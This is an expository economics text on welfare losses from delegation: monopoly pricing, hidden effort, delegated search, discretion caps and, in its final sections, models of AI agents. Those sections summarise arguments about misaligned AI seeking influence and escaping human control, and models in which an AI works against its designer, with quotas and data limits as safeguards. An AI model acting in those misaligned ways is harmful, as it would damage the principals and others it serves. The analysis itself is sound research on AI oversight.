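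Suppose v is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the good costs nothing to make. A price of p sells with probability 1 − p, so revenue is p(1 − p) and the best price is ½. The seller earns ¼ and the buyer's expected gain is ⅛, a total of ⅜. Giving the good away would create ½, so the seller's best price again yields three quarters of the possible surplus. Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2016), in *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability*, interpret a principal who pays for success as the only buyer in a market, who buys less to keep the price down. This interpretation explains the match, since the vendor's supply of success is a straight line, like the demand for the seller's good here.

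A different distribution removes any limit on the loss. Let the probability that the buyer's value is below v be

F(v) = 1 − 1/v

for v from 1 up to a cap H, with the remaining probability of 1/H on H itself. A price of p sells with probability 1/p, so every price from 1 to H earns exactly 1. The seller may as well choose H. It then sells with probability 1/H to a buyer who values the good at H, and total welfare is 1. At a price of 1 every buyer would buy, and welfare would be the average value, which is

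1 + ∫₁ᴴ (1/x) dx = 1 + ln H,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If H is 100, the seller's choice leaves 18% of the possible welfare. As H grows, the share falls towards zero, though slowly. For the loss to reach 90%, the highest value must be about 8,100 times the lowest.

The seller is indifferent between a price of H and a price of 1, but a slight increase in the highest value makes H the single best price, and a slight increase in the lowest value does the same for the lowest price. Almost identical markets can therefore have a wedge of nearly everything or of nothing. The seller could remove such a wedge by switching to the efficient price, with almost no loss of revenue.

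With one buyer, no other distribution with the same range of values does worse. Let R be the seller's best revenue. A price of x earns x times the probability that the value is at least x. This cannot exceed R, so that probability is at most R/x. Adding up these probabilities from the lowest value to the highest shows that the average value is at most R(1 + ln r), where r is the ratio of the highest value to the lowest. Welfare at the seller's price is at least R, since no buyer pays more than the good is worth to them. The efficient welfare is therefore at most 1 + ln r times the welfare at the seller's price.

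Demand for a real product can come close to this worst case. Kremer and Snyder's *Worst case deadweight loss theory and implications* calculates world demand from data on the global income distribution, assuming that people's willingness to pay for a product is proportional to their income. Under the resulting demand curve, which is close to the worst case, a monopolist with no production costs would sell only to the richest 19% of people, and its price would destroy 36% of the total surplus. The loss could reach 71% if the product had a development cost slightly above the expected profit, because the monopolist would then not develop it. A principal deciding whether to set up a delegation has the same incentive to stay out, because the agent's rent is part of the social gain but not of the principal's.

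These losses are large because the distribution of values has a thick tail, meaning that very high values remain fairly likely. If the probability of a value above v is e^(−v), values again have no upper limit, but high ones are rare. The seller's best price is then 1, which yields 74% of the efficient surplus. Aggarwal, Goel and Mehta (2009), in *Efficiency of (Revenue-)Optimal Mechanisms*, study auctions of one item under the monotone hazard rate condition, which rules out thick tails. Under this condition, as v rises, a buyer whose value is at least v becomes no less likely to have a value very close to v. The revenue-maximising auction then needs extra bidders only in proportion to the logarithm of k to create as much welfare as an efficient auction with k bidders.

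*Efficiency Loss in Revenue Optimal Auctions* (Abhishek and Hajek, 2010) limits the number of possible values instead. When each buyer independently has one of two possible values, the seller's best auction loses at most half of the efficient welfare. A single buyer whose value is 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 1 nearly reaches this limit. Charging 100 earns the seller as much on average as charging 1, but gives an expected welfare of 1 when 1.99 was possible. For more than two values, the paper bounds the loss when a seller offers one item to buyers whose values come independently from the same distribution. These bounds depend on the number of buyers, the number of possible values and the ratio of the highest value to the lowest. If the buyers' distributions differ, the worst case with many buyers is almost as bad as with one, so competition does not guarantee a smaller loss.

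### Bounds for hidden effort

Balmaceda and colleagues prove comparable bounds for an agent that cannot pay fines. The agent chooses among E effort levels, and π₁ to π_E are the probabilities of the best possible outcome at each level, from the lowest effort to the highest. The first-best welfare divided by welfare at the principal's optimum is at most

1 + (π₂ − π₁)/π₂ + … + (π_E − π_{E−1})/π_E.

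Each fraction is less than 1, so the ratio cannot exceed the number of effort levels. It also cannot exceed 1 + ln(π_E/π₁), however many levels there are.

The proof assumes that both parties are risk-neutral and that the agent would otherwise get zero. Better outcomes must be stronger evidence of higher effort, and the agent's cost of raising the probability of the best outcome by a given amount must not fall as effort increases. Welfare must also have a single peak as effort rises. Under these conditions, the principal's payoff from inducing any effort level up to the efficient one is at least the welfare gained by moving to it from the level below. If the principal chooses a level below the efficient one, each further step up to the efficient level therefore adds no more welfare than the principal's current payoff. With E levels there are at most E − 1 such steps, so the lost welfare is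 at most E − 1 times that payoff. The same inequality shows that the principal would not make a loss if a planner required the efficient level.

In the job example, the probability of success is 0.5 with low effort and 1 with high effort, so the bound is 1.5. The actual ratio after AI arrives is 6.5/4.5, or 1.44, which is close to the worst case. For an AI agent that can raise its chance of success from 1% to 90% by using more computing time, the logarithmic bound is 5.5, which guarantees only 18% of the first best. In the vendor example, zero effort gives no chance of success, so the logarithmic bound is infinite, even though the principal's optimum delivers three quarters of the surplus. A high bound is therefore weak evidence of a large loss. Finding the usual size of the loss requires data, such as the estimates for regulated firms.

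The contract behind these bounds is also rather artificial, because it pays a bonus only for the best outcome. Balmaceda and colleagues acknowledge that if outcomes could vary continuously, the contract would have to offer an infinite bonus for an event with zero probability. They find the same worst case, a ratio of E, when the principal must use linear contracts, which pay a fixed amount plus a share of output. For an agent doing any number of identical, independent tasks with two effort levels each, the ratio stays below 2. They also cite work by Babaioff and others on several agents working together, in which the loss can be unlimited if the agents' efforts complement each other.

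### Delegated search

Some principals cannot offer bonuses and can only accept or reject what the agent proposes. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) ask how much such a principal loses in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*. An agent examines n candidate solutions, drawn independently from the same distribution, and proposes one. Each candidate has a value x for the principal and a value y for the agent. The principal sees only the proposed candidate. If it searched through all n candidates itself, it would choose the one with the highest x, called x*. Its ideal payoff is the average value of x*.

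The principal announces a threshold T and accepts any proposal with x above T. The agent then proposes whichever acceptable candidate it likes best, which may be the worst acceptable one for the principal. Kleinberg and Kleinberg set T at the median of x*, so that with probability ½ at least one candidate passes. (The argument needs a small adjustment if x can equal T exactly.)

The principal's payoff has two parts. Half the time it accepts something, and it then gets at least T, which contributes T/2. It may also get more than T. Take any one candidate. With probability at least ½, none of the other candidates passes, and if this one does, the agent has to propose it. The principal then gets the full excess of x over T. Its expected payoff is therefore at least

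½[T + Σ E max(xᵢ − T, 0)],

where E denotes an average and the sum runs over all n candidates. The best candidate cannot be worth more than T plus the sum of all the excesses, so the bracket is at least the average of x*. The principal thus secures at least half of its ideal payoff, however hostile the agent's preferences are.

Suppose the agent examines two candidates, their values to the principal are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent always prefers the one that is worse for the principal. The ideal payoff is 0.67. A principal who accepts anything gets 0.33, the median threshold of 0.71 gives 0.42, and the best threshold, 0.41, gives 0.55. The principal needs to know how many candidates the agent examined and how the candidates' values to the principal are distributed, but not what the agent wants.

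If the two parties' values are independent and vary continuously, the principal can secure 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the ideal payoff by setting a threshold. If it can also see the agent's value for the proposal, and there are many candidates, it can secure about 74.5% by demanding more for itself from proposals that are very good for the agent. These results come from a connection to *prophet inequalities*, which concern a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each immediately. The agent considers candidates in its own order of preference until it reaches an acceptable one, much as the gambler considers prizes in order of arrival. The principal's threshold corresponds to the gambler's rule for when to stop.

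These guarantees all concern the principal's payoff and put no limit on the welfare wedge. Suppose each of two candidates is equally likely to be a plain solution, worth 1 to both parties, or a lopsided one, worth 0.5 to the principal and 100 to the agent. The principal does best by accepting only plain solutions, which gives it 0.75 on average, or 86% of its ideal payoff, and yields a total surplus of 1.5. If it accepted both kinds, total surplus would be about 76, but its payoff would fall to 0.63. The principal therefore rejects lopsided solutions, and 98% of the possible surplus is lost, although the agent could easily pay the principal to accept them if payments were possible.

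## Theory without payments: how much discretion to allow

Many principals cannot pay an agent according to results. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, give several reasons: the law may forbid a regulator to tax or subsidise the firm it regulates, governments rarely compensate one another in money, and people would consider some payments improper. The principal can then influence the agent only by limiting what it may do.

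A farm owner might employ a manager on a fixed salary to decide how much fertiliser each field gets. The manager tests the soil and knows what each field needs, but she likes big harvests and would use more than is profitable. If the owner lets her use any amount, she overspends on every field, but if he fixes the amount himself, he makes no use of what she knows.

Amador and Bagwell credit the economist Bengt Holmström with first defining this problem, in 1977. The principal lists the permitted actions, and the agent then learns the facts and picks the permitted action it likes best. Holmström observed that in practice the list is often a single interval, as with a spending limit.

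### The principal's cap

Let θ be the most profitable amount of fertiliser for a field, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the manager uses an amount a, the owner loses (a − θ)². The manager would like to use θ + b, where b is her bias, and she loses (a − θ − b)².

Under a cap of c, she uses θ + b when that is below c, and otherwise uses c. The cap therefore binds in fields where θ is above c − b. In those fields θ averages (1 + c − b)/2, and the owner wants the cap to equal this average. If it were lower, raising it would do him more good in the fields that need more than the cap than harm in those that need less. Setting

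c = (1 + c − b)/2

gives c = 1 − b.

With a bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.8 and binds in 40% of fields. Half of those fields need more than 0.8 and get too little, and the other half still get too much. The owner's expected loss is b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.029. It would be 0.04 if he set no limit, and 0.083 if he ignored the manager and put 0.5 on every field. The cap falls as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.5 it reaches 0.5, the least the manager would ever want to use, so she has no discretion left.

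### The planner's cap

Suppose first that a planner gives the manager's payoff the same weight as the owner's. The two losses add up to

(a − θ)² + (a − θ − b)² = 2(a − θ − b/2)² + b²/2,

so the planner's ideal amount is θ + b/2, halfway between what the owner and the manager want. The planner sets the cap equal to the average of this ideal in the fields where the cap binds:

c = (1 + c − b)/2 + b/2,

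which gives c = 1. The owner allows too little discretion, because he ignores what his limit costs the manager.

Now suppose that the manager's payoff does not count, but fertiliser washes into a river and each unit does harm of 2γ to people downstream. The social loss is (a − θ)² + 2γa, which is smallest at a = θ − γ. The same step gives

c = (1 + c − b)/2 − γ,

or c = 1 − b − 2γ. The owner now allows too much discretion.

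For b = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the expected losses are:

| Rule | Owner's loss | Manager's loss | Harm downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.140 |
| Cap of 1 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.136 |
| Cap of 0.8 (owner's choice) | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.124 |
| Cap of 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.072 | 0.104 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.100 |

A planner who counts both the owner and the people downstream adds the first and last columns, which gives 0.153 at the owner's cap of 0.8 and 0.144 at the planner's cap of 0.6. Even if everyone knew what each field needed, the best use of fertiliser would still do 0.09 of damage. Relative to this first best, the expected social loss is about 0.063 at the owner's cap and 0.054 at the planner's. Of the 0.063, 0.054 is information loss and the remaining 0.009 is the welfare wedge.

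The wedge is small here partly because the owner already restrains the manager in his own interest. In general it equals 4γ²(b + γ/3), so it grows with both the manager's bias and the harm. Raising the cap slightly above 0.8 barely lowers the owner's payoff, but it puts more fertiliser on 40% of the fields. Each extra unit does 0.2 of harm, so the marginal wedge is −0.08. A charge of 2γ per unit would lead the owner to choose a cap of 0.6 himself.

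If the manager's payoff counts and the river does not, the total is the sum of the first two columns. It is 0.051 at the owner's cap and 0.037 at the planner's cap of 1, a wedge of 0.013. Even no limit, at 0.040, would be better than the owner's cap.

The direction of the owner's error is thus a question about welfare weights. If the manager's payoff has a weight of α and the river also counts, the planner's cap is

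c = 1 − b + 2(αb − γ)/(1 + α).

The owner allows too little discretion if αb is greater than γ and too much if it is smaller. In the example the two are equal at α = 0.5, so the owner's cap is right. At α = 1 the planner would raise the cap to 0.9 despite the harm to the river. If the AI agent's payoff has no weight, the planner's objective differs from the owner's only by the harm, so the owner always allows too much discretion.

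A fixed fee can remove the part of the wedge that comes from ignoring the agent's payoff. Raising the cap from 0.8 to 1 lowers the owner's payoff by 0.005 and raises the manager's by 0.019, so both gain if the manager accepts a salary cut of 0.01. Amador and Bagwell (2011), in a draft of the same paper, discuss a model of this kind by Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov, in which an initial payment compensates the agent for the limits on its choice. When the two parties have equal stakes, the principal's best cap in that model is 1. The bargain fails if the salary is already at a legal minimum or if the agent has no salary to give up. It also doesn't account for the interests of people downstream, who are not party to it.

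A biased agent can also be better for society than an obedient one. A manager who dislikes pollution and wants to use θ − 0.1 would choose what the second planner wants. The planner would give her full discretion, but the owner would require her to use at least 0.1 on every field.

### When a cap is the best rule

The owner could choose a more complicated list, such as one that bans some middling amounts. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that a single interval is best when the agent's preferences are sufficiently close to the principal's. Amador and Bagwell give a simple test for a cap. The difference between the two parties' payoffs must depend only on the action, and not on the facts that the agent privately knows. High values of θ must be at least as likely as low ones. Finally, the agent's payoff must be no more than twice as sharply curved as the principal's,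 where the curvature is how quickly losses mount as the action moves away from the ideal. (The test also requires that the agent always wants a higher action than the principal, and that the best cap leaves some discretion.)

The fertiliser example passes this test for the owner and for both planners. The caps of 0.8, 1 and 0.6 are therefore the best rules of any shape, and allowing other rules would not change the wedges calculated above.

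Whether banning some amounts helps the owner depends on how likely different values of θ are. Suppose the owner bans amounts between 0.4 and 0.5. A manager who wanted 0.43 now uses 0.4, which the owner prefers, but a manager who wanted 0.47 now uses 0.5, which the owner likes less. If all values of θ are equally likely, these changes cancel out on average, but fertiliser use becomes more erratic, which hurts the owner slightly. If fields with low needs were much more common, more fields would move down than up, and the ban could benefit the owner. With a bias of 0.2, a narrow gap helps the owner only where the likelihood of θ falls by more than 5% for each 0.01 rise in θ. For the planner, who counts harm to the river, the manager's effective bias is 0.3 and the threshold is about 3.3%. The planner may therefore want a gap where the owner prefers an unbroken range.

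Gaps between permitted actions also help the principal when the agent reacts too weakly to what it knows. Suppose θ is again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the principal wants θ, but the agent moves only a quarter as far from 0.5 as it should, so its choices all lie between 0.375 and 0.625. With full discretion, the principal's expected loss is 0.047. If the principal permits only 0.25 and 0.75, the agent always picks the right one, and the loss falls to 0.021. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, give conditions under which it is best to permit only separate actions, or a mixture of separate actions and intervals. They mention hospitals that let volunteers choose only from set shifts.

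A principal might also allow exceptions to a cap if the agent completes tedious paperwork, which takes up both sides' time but discourages the agent from asking too often. In Ambrus and Egorov's model, as Amador and Bagwell present it, a plain cap is better unless the principal has more at stake than the agent.

Trade agreements use caps of this kind. Members of the World Trade Organization promise to keep each tariff at or below an agreed maximum, and many set tariffs well below it. In Amador and Bagwell's model, each government privately knows how much political pressure it faces from domestic producers, and a higher tariff hurts the other country. Governments negotiate the cap to maximise their joint welfare, so they take this harm into account, as the planner would and the owner would not, at least to the extent that the governments' own payoffs measure welfare. Payments could improve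 on the cap, but only if little of the money is lost in the transfer.

### Control and the agent's effort

The manager in these examples knows without effort what each field needs. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study an agent who must make an effort to learn the facts. They distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A principal with formal authority can overrule the agent, but one who knows too little will approve whatever the agent proposes, which gives the agent real authority. Shareholders and boards of directors are often principals of this kind.

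Suppose that the owner and the manager are choosing a new crop. Most crops would do badly, so neither would pick one blindly. The owner's favourite is worth 1 to him and 0.6 to the manager, and her favourite is worth 1 to her and 0.6 to him. The owner has an even chance of learning which crop is which. The manager learns it with probability e, at a cost to her of e²/2. (Aghion and Tirole also let the principal choose how hard to investigate.)

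If the owner keeps formal authority, the manager's research matters only when he has learned nothing, which is half the time. Learning is then worth 1 to her, so she chooses e = 0.5. If she has formal authority, her research always matters, but if she learns nothing, she can still follow the owner's advice, which is worth 0.3 to her on average. Learning therefore adds 0.7, and she chooses e = 0.7.

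| | Owner keeps authority | Manager has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's effort | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Owner's payoff | 0.650 | 0.570 |
| Manager's payoff | 0.425 | 0.545 |
| Total | 1.075 | 1.115 |

The owner keeps authority because the extra effort is not worth the loss of control to him. A planner who weighs both people's interests equally would give authority to the manager. The owner would do so only if her favourite crop were worth at least 0.78 to him, while the planner would do so at 0.51 or more. Aghion and Tirole assume that many potential agents compete for the position, so the principal considers only its own interests when allocating authority. They note that where agents are scarce, a principal can recruit one more easily by handing over decisions that matter a lot to the agent, which brings its choice closer to the planner's.

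Harm to outsiders is instead a reason for the planner to favour less delegation. Giving the manager authority increases effort, which raises the probability that somebody finds a crop worth planting from 75% to 85%. If each new crop did more than 0.4 of damage to the neighbours, the planner would want the owner to keep control.

A principal can also encourage effort by knowing less. If the owner keeps authority but learns the facts with a probability below one third, he does worse than if he never learned them, because the prospect of being overruled discourages the manager. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) finds the same effect when an AI supplies the principal's information. Aghion and Tirole list several things that keep a principal from interfering, including urgent decisions and having too many subordinates to supervise.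 A planner would value these constraints more than the owner does. In the example, total welfare is higher with an owner who never learns the facts than with one who learns them up to 55% of the time.

### Delegating or asking for advice

Instead of delegating, a principal can ask the agent for advice and then decide. Wouter Dessein compared the two in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). An agent giving advice has a reason to exaggerate. If the farm owner believed whatever the manager told him about a field, she would overstate its needs by 0.2. He would expect this and discount what she said, so precise reports would influence him no more than vague ones.

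Some vague advice is still credible. With a bias of 0.2, the most informative credible advice has just two messages, "low" for fields with θ below 0.1 and "high" for the rest. The owner responds to "low" with 0.05 and to "high" with 0.55, the average needs of the two groups. At θ = 0.1 the manager wants 0.3, which is equally far from both amounts, so she has no reason to lie about fields on either side. The owner's expected loss is 0.061, compared with only 0.04 if he let her decide without any limit.

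In this model, advice contains information only when the agent's bias is below 0.25, and in that range the owner does better with full delegation than with advice. He still delegates up to a bias of about 0.29, and above that he decides on his own. Dessein similarly concludes that, in general, a principal should delegate unless the agent's bias is large compared with the principal's uncertainty.

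A planner who weighs the owner and the manager equally would delegate whatever the bias. Under delegation, the owner loses b² and the manager loses nothing. When the owner decides, the amounts he chooses are right for him on average, so the manager loses b² on top of the loss each suffers from the owner's ignorance. Once the bias exceeds 0.29, the owner refuses to delegate, and their combined loss is 0.17 higher than it would be under delegation.

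Counting the harm to the river reverses this conclusion too. Delegation raises the average amount of fertiliser from 0.5 to 0.7, which adds 0.04 of harm and saves the owner only 0.021. If the manager's payoff does not count, the planner would prefer the owner to listen to the manager's advice and decide himself. A cap of 0.6 would be better still, but it works only if the owner can commit to not interfering when the manager stays below it.

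### Price caps

The regulator of a monopoly often has powers much like the farm owner's. It can limit the firm's price but cannot pay or tax the firm. Amador and Bagwell study what such a regulator should do when only the firm knows its costs. Left alone, the firm charges too much, so the natural limit is a cap on the price. But unlike the farm manager, the firm can shut down, which complicates the problem.

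In the earlier example of a buyer and a supplier, suppose that consumers will buy q units at a price of 10 − q, and that the firm's cost per unit is spread evenly between 2 and 4. An unregulated firm would charge between 6 and 7. If the regulator followed the rule for the farm owner and gave profits and consumers' gains equal weight, it would cap the price at the average cost, 3. This would be nearly perfect if firms had to produce, as Alonso and Matouschek assume. But a firm with a cost above 3 would close, so expected welfare would be only 14.

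The best cap is 4, at which even the highest-cost firm breaks even. Expected welfare is then 24, compared with 24.67 at the first best. The 0.67 shortfall is due to asymmetric information, since a planner who weighs everyone equally and cannot make payments would set the same cap.

A regulator who cared only about consumers would also set the price cap at 4. A lower cap would make the product cheaper when the firm's costs are low, but consumers would lose more from the firm closing when its costs are high. With payments, prices depended on the weight the regulator gave to profit. Removing payments can therefore eliminate the difference between the regulator's choice and society's, but it increases the loss from asymmetric information.

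Amador and Bagwell prove that a price cap is the best rule under conditions like those for the farm owner. These conditions hold if high costs are at least as likely as low ones and the benefit to consumers is not too sharply curved compared with the firm's profit. If high costs are at least as likely as low ones and a 1% rise in price reduces sales by the same percentage at every price, the best cap keeps every firm in business, whatever weight the regulator gives to profit.

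The weight on profit can matter again when the firm has a fixed cost, which raises the price it needs to break even. With the example's linear demand and uniformly distributed costs, keeping the highest-cost firm open may require a cap above the price that the lowest-cost firm would charge if unregulated. Amador and Bagwell show that, in that case, even a regulator who weighs profits and consumers equally sets a lower cap and lets a firm with very high costs close. As long as a price cap remains the best rule, a regulator who gives profit less weight sets the cap at least as low, and so may shut out firms that a planner with equal weights would keep open.

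## Models written for AI agents

Economists built their models of rent and discretion for people and firms, whose goals are money, leisure or influence. In a few later models, the agent is an AI system or a person who works with one. Researchers still disagree about whether agency theory applies to AI, and the answer depends on which part of the theory one uses.

### Does agency theory fit AI?

AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, some of them seek influence, and humans gradually lose control. Economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear does not fit the large economic literature on agency failures. He took Christiano to mean that AI agents would extract enormous rents, and he put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI differs radically from the cases economists have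 studied.

For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) raised this with Christiano, who said he expected only ordinary rents. He worried about what AI systems might later do with their wealth, such as fight humans or compete with them for scarce resources. Agency models predict what an agent earns from its task, not how it uses the earnings, so Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature is weak evidence either way.

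They also found that economists had rarely studied the conditions that matter most for advanced AI. After a long search, they knew of only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that a court enforces the contract and that the principal knows every action the agent could take, but in many imagined AI accidents, the harm comes from an action the principal overlooked. Hanson answered that human agency relations are full of such oversights too, and that one can accuse any theory of depending on its assumptions.

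Commenting on the same essay, Wei Dai asked why agents that compete for work would earn any rent. The software vendor example suggests that the vendor's rent survives competition because it has no money to pay up front to win the job and would work less if the company cut its bonus. Rent from hidden costs is easier to compete away, because a principal can auction the task. Carlier and Davidson point out that AI systems are easy to copy, which should make such competition stronger.

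Rent is also too narrow a measure of harm because it includes only the principal's losses, and an accident with a powerful AI could hurt everyone. Carlier and Davidson add that a principal under competitive pressure, perhaps in a war, might knowingly accept a risk of catastrophe that leaves humanity worse off on average. They think public economics is better suited to this problem than agency theory.

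A more basic objection is that an AI has no interests for incentive pay to appeal to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that delegating to AI causes losses "without any divergence of interest". The principal cannot fully specify its objective, and the agent may act on information that the principal never sees and would have rejected, such as a claim on a vendor's web page. Incentive pay solves neither problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) similarly contrasts the self-interested agents of standard theory, who may shirk, with AI systems, which are not conscious and follow algorithms designed to maximise specified objectives.

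But the principal may specify the wrong objective, and training may give the agent a different one again. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) states that an agent's objective can diverge from the principal's without psychological self-interest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared an AI's objective to an incomplete contract, such as an order for peas that does not specify what happens if the peas are rotten. The standard summary of American agency law, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), observes that no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands", and although an AI agent is an automaton, it does not execute commands perfectly either.

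The objection weakens the theory of payments much more than the theory of discretion. Paying an agent works only if the agent values something the principal can supply. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing time could replace wages, but this assumes an AI that wants computing time for its own purposes. A limit on discretion doesn't require that assumption. The farm owner's cap on fertiliser would be just as useful if the manager were a program with a faulty formula that always added 0.2 to the right amount. Carlier and Davidson doubt the value of these models for a different reason, which is that the models assume the agent cannot escape its limits.

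The theory of rent may not apply even to AI agents that respond to rewards. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, note that raising an AI agent's reward need not cost the designer money, and a designer who pays nothing for rewards has no reason to sacrifice value to reduce rent.

### When the designer does not know whether the AI is aligned

Unlike the farm owner, who knew the manager's bias, a designer who hands decisions to an AI may not even know which way the AI is biased. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study a designer who faces an AI that is either aligned, and maximises the designer's payoff, or misaligned, and minimises it.

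Their main example is a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms others. The designer, say a hospital, gains 1 from each patient the treatment helps, loses 1 from each it harms, and gets 0 from each untreated patient. It knows what share of each age group would benefit, but not which patients. An AI could identify those patients from scans, genetic markers and doctors' notes. To protect itself, the hospital can fix how many patients the AI treats in each group, and it can limit how much the AI's data reveal.

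For example, a hospital might have 900 patients aged 18 to 39, of whom 400 would benefit from treatment and 500 would suffer. Without the AI, the hospital does best to treat nobody, because treating everybody would give a payoff of −100. If the hospital gives the AI unlimited data and a quota of 400 patients, the payoff is 400 if the AI is aligned and picks the patients who would benefit, but −400 if it is misaligned and picks 400 who would suffer. With any smaller quota of n patients, the payoff can range from −n to n.

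On a graph of best cases against worst cases, these outcomes form a straight line. A quota limits the damage, since without one a misaligned AI could treat all 500 patients who would suffer. But any change to the quota that raises the potential gain by one unit also raises the potential loss by one unit.

Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer maximises a weighted average of the worst and best cases, with weights η and 1 − η. Because the line is straight, a hospital with η above ½ treats nobody, and one with η below ½ uses the full quota of 400.

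Limiting the data improves the hospital's ratio of potential gain to potential loss. Suppose the hospital chooses data that can identify patients who are certain to benefit but can never put a patient's chance of benefiting below one third. Such data can single out at most 150 patients who are certain to benefit. The other 750 include 250 who would benefit, but all 750 look the same, each with a chance of exactly one third. With a quota of 150, an aligned AI earns 150. A misaligned AI fills the quota from the other 750 patients, but it cannot avoid helping a third of those it treats, so it helps 50 and harms 100, for a net loss of only 50. The hospital now gets three units of potential gain for each unit of potential loss.

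A higher floor on what the data can show improves this ratio but reduces the number of patients whom an aligned AI can identify. For η = 5/8, the trade-off looks like this:

| Lowest chance of benefit the data can show | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | −400 | −100 |
| 1/4 | 233 | 233 | −117 | 15 |
| 1/3 | 150 | 150 | −50 | 25 |
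| 2/5 | 67 | 67 | −13 | 17 |
| 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If p is the share of the group that benefits, and p is below ½, the best floor is

1 − √[(1 − p)/(2η)],

which is 1/3 here. (A hospital that worries little about the worst case sets no floor, and one that worries a great deal does not use the AI.)

The hospital should not limit the data in the other direction. If the data could never show a chance of benefit above 80%, the AI would need to treat 214 patients to make full use of the data. The best case would fall to 129 and the worst case to −71. In groups where most patients benefit, the hospital would otherwise treat everybody, so the AI's job is to decide whom not to treat. For these groups, the hospital should let the data show that treatment is certain to harm a patient, but not that it is certain to help.

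The same reasoning shows which groups to hand over. The floor cannot be higher than p, because the patients' chances must average p. This limits the ratio of potential gain to potential loss to 1/(1 − 2p), which is 9 for the young patients. Among patients over 75, only 10% benefit, and the ratio cannot exceed 1.25. A hospital with η = 5/8 needs a ratio of at least 5/3, so it uses the AI for the young patients and not for the oldest. In general, the designer relies on the AI only if

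η < 1/(1 + 2|p − ½|).

The cutoff is 0.90 for the young patients, 0.71 for those aged 40 to 75 (70% of whom benefit), and 0.56 for the oldest. As a hospital becomes more cautious, it stops using the AI first for patients whose usual treatment decision is already clear, and last for those whose odds of benefiting are nearly even.

Fudenberg and Liang compute only the designer's payoff. A planner would also count harm that the hospital does not bear. Suppose each harmful treatment also imposes a loss of 1 on the patient's family. Under the hospital's best design, the worst case for society is then 50 − 200 = −150, and the weighted average is −37.5 instead of 25. An equally cautious planner would not use the AI for this group, because even the highest floor would offer only 1.5 units of gain per unit of loss. The resulting wedge of 37.5 is in a weighted average of two extremes, not in expected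 welfare, because the model assigns no probability to misalignment. A planner might also choose a different η, for instance if the hospital could go bankrupt and leave others to bear the worst case.

The model's two types of AI are extreme, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work. The floor poses a harder practical problem, because a hospital would have to know how much its data could reveal to a system that finds patterns its staff cannot. A pattern the hospital missed would remove the protection.

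### How much misalignment a principal can accept

An agent that always worked against its principal would be useless without such limits, but most agents are only somewhat misaligned. People do delegate to agents like these, such as financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when an AI is aligned enough to be given a task. Their answer depends on how aligned the AI is, how accurate its beliefs are, and its *reach*, the range of decisions it can get access to.

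One proven result is that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if, after learning exactly what the agent believed and valued, she would agree with its ranking of any two actions that she did not consider equally good. If they disagreed about such a pair, she should not delegate a choice between just those two actions.

Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. Suppose that a principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and that she will be offered a bet that returns a dollar if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her agent reports a 60% chance when rain is certain and a 40% chance when dry weather is certain. If she knew this, she would often disagree with the agent. When it reports 60%, for example, she would pay 90 cents for the bet, but the agent would refuse. She should still let it decide, because at every price its choices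 earn her at least as much on average as she would earn by deciding without its report.

Reach can matter more than either accuracy or alignment. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each decides whether to open boxes with uncertain contents. Alice has access to three boxes, with average values of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob has access to the same three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. Neither opens a box with a negative average, so Alice earns 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9. Alice should delegate to Bob even if he keeps up to 1.23 per box for himself. (Herrmann and colleagues use a score that also penalises missed gains, and it gives the same verdict.)

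This calculation also counts only the principal's payoff, and a planner might disagree most about the value of reach. Herrmann and colleagues mention sophisticated manipulation as an option that an AI might have and a human might lack. If the contents of Bob's two extra boxes were taken from other people, they would add nothing to total welfare. Bob would then contribute 0.4 per box and Alice 0.67, so a planner would want Alice to decide for herself, even though she would still prefer to delegate.

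### Holding back an AI to keep people working

Many organisations use AI alongside employees rather than in place of them. Athey and colleagues adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to this case. An AI and an employee both look for a good project, and the principal decides which of them has the final say. The AI always recommends the principal's favourite project when it finds it. Only the employee has to make an effort to search.

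Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth 1 to the principal and 0.72 to the employee, and the employee's favourite is worth 0.9 to the principal and 0.8 to the employee. The employee finds out which project is which with probability e, and the effort this takes lowers the employee's payoff by e²/2. The best available AI succeeds half the time.

| | No AI | AI has authority | Employee has authority |
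|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's effort | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Principal's payoff | 0.720 | 0.680 | 0.676 |
| Employee's payoff | 0.320 | 0.440 | 0.457 |
| Total | 1.040 | 1.120 | 1.133 |

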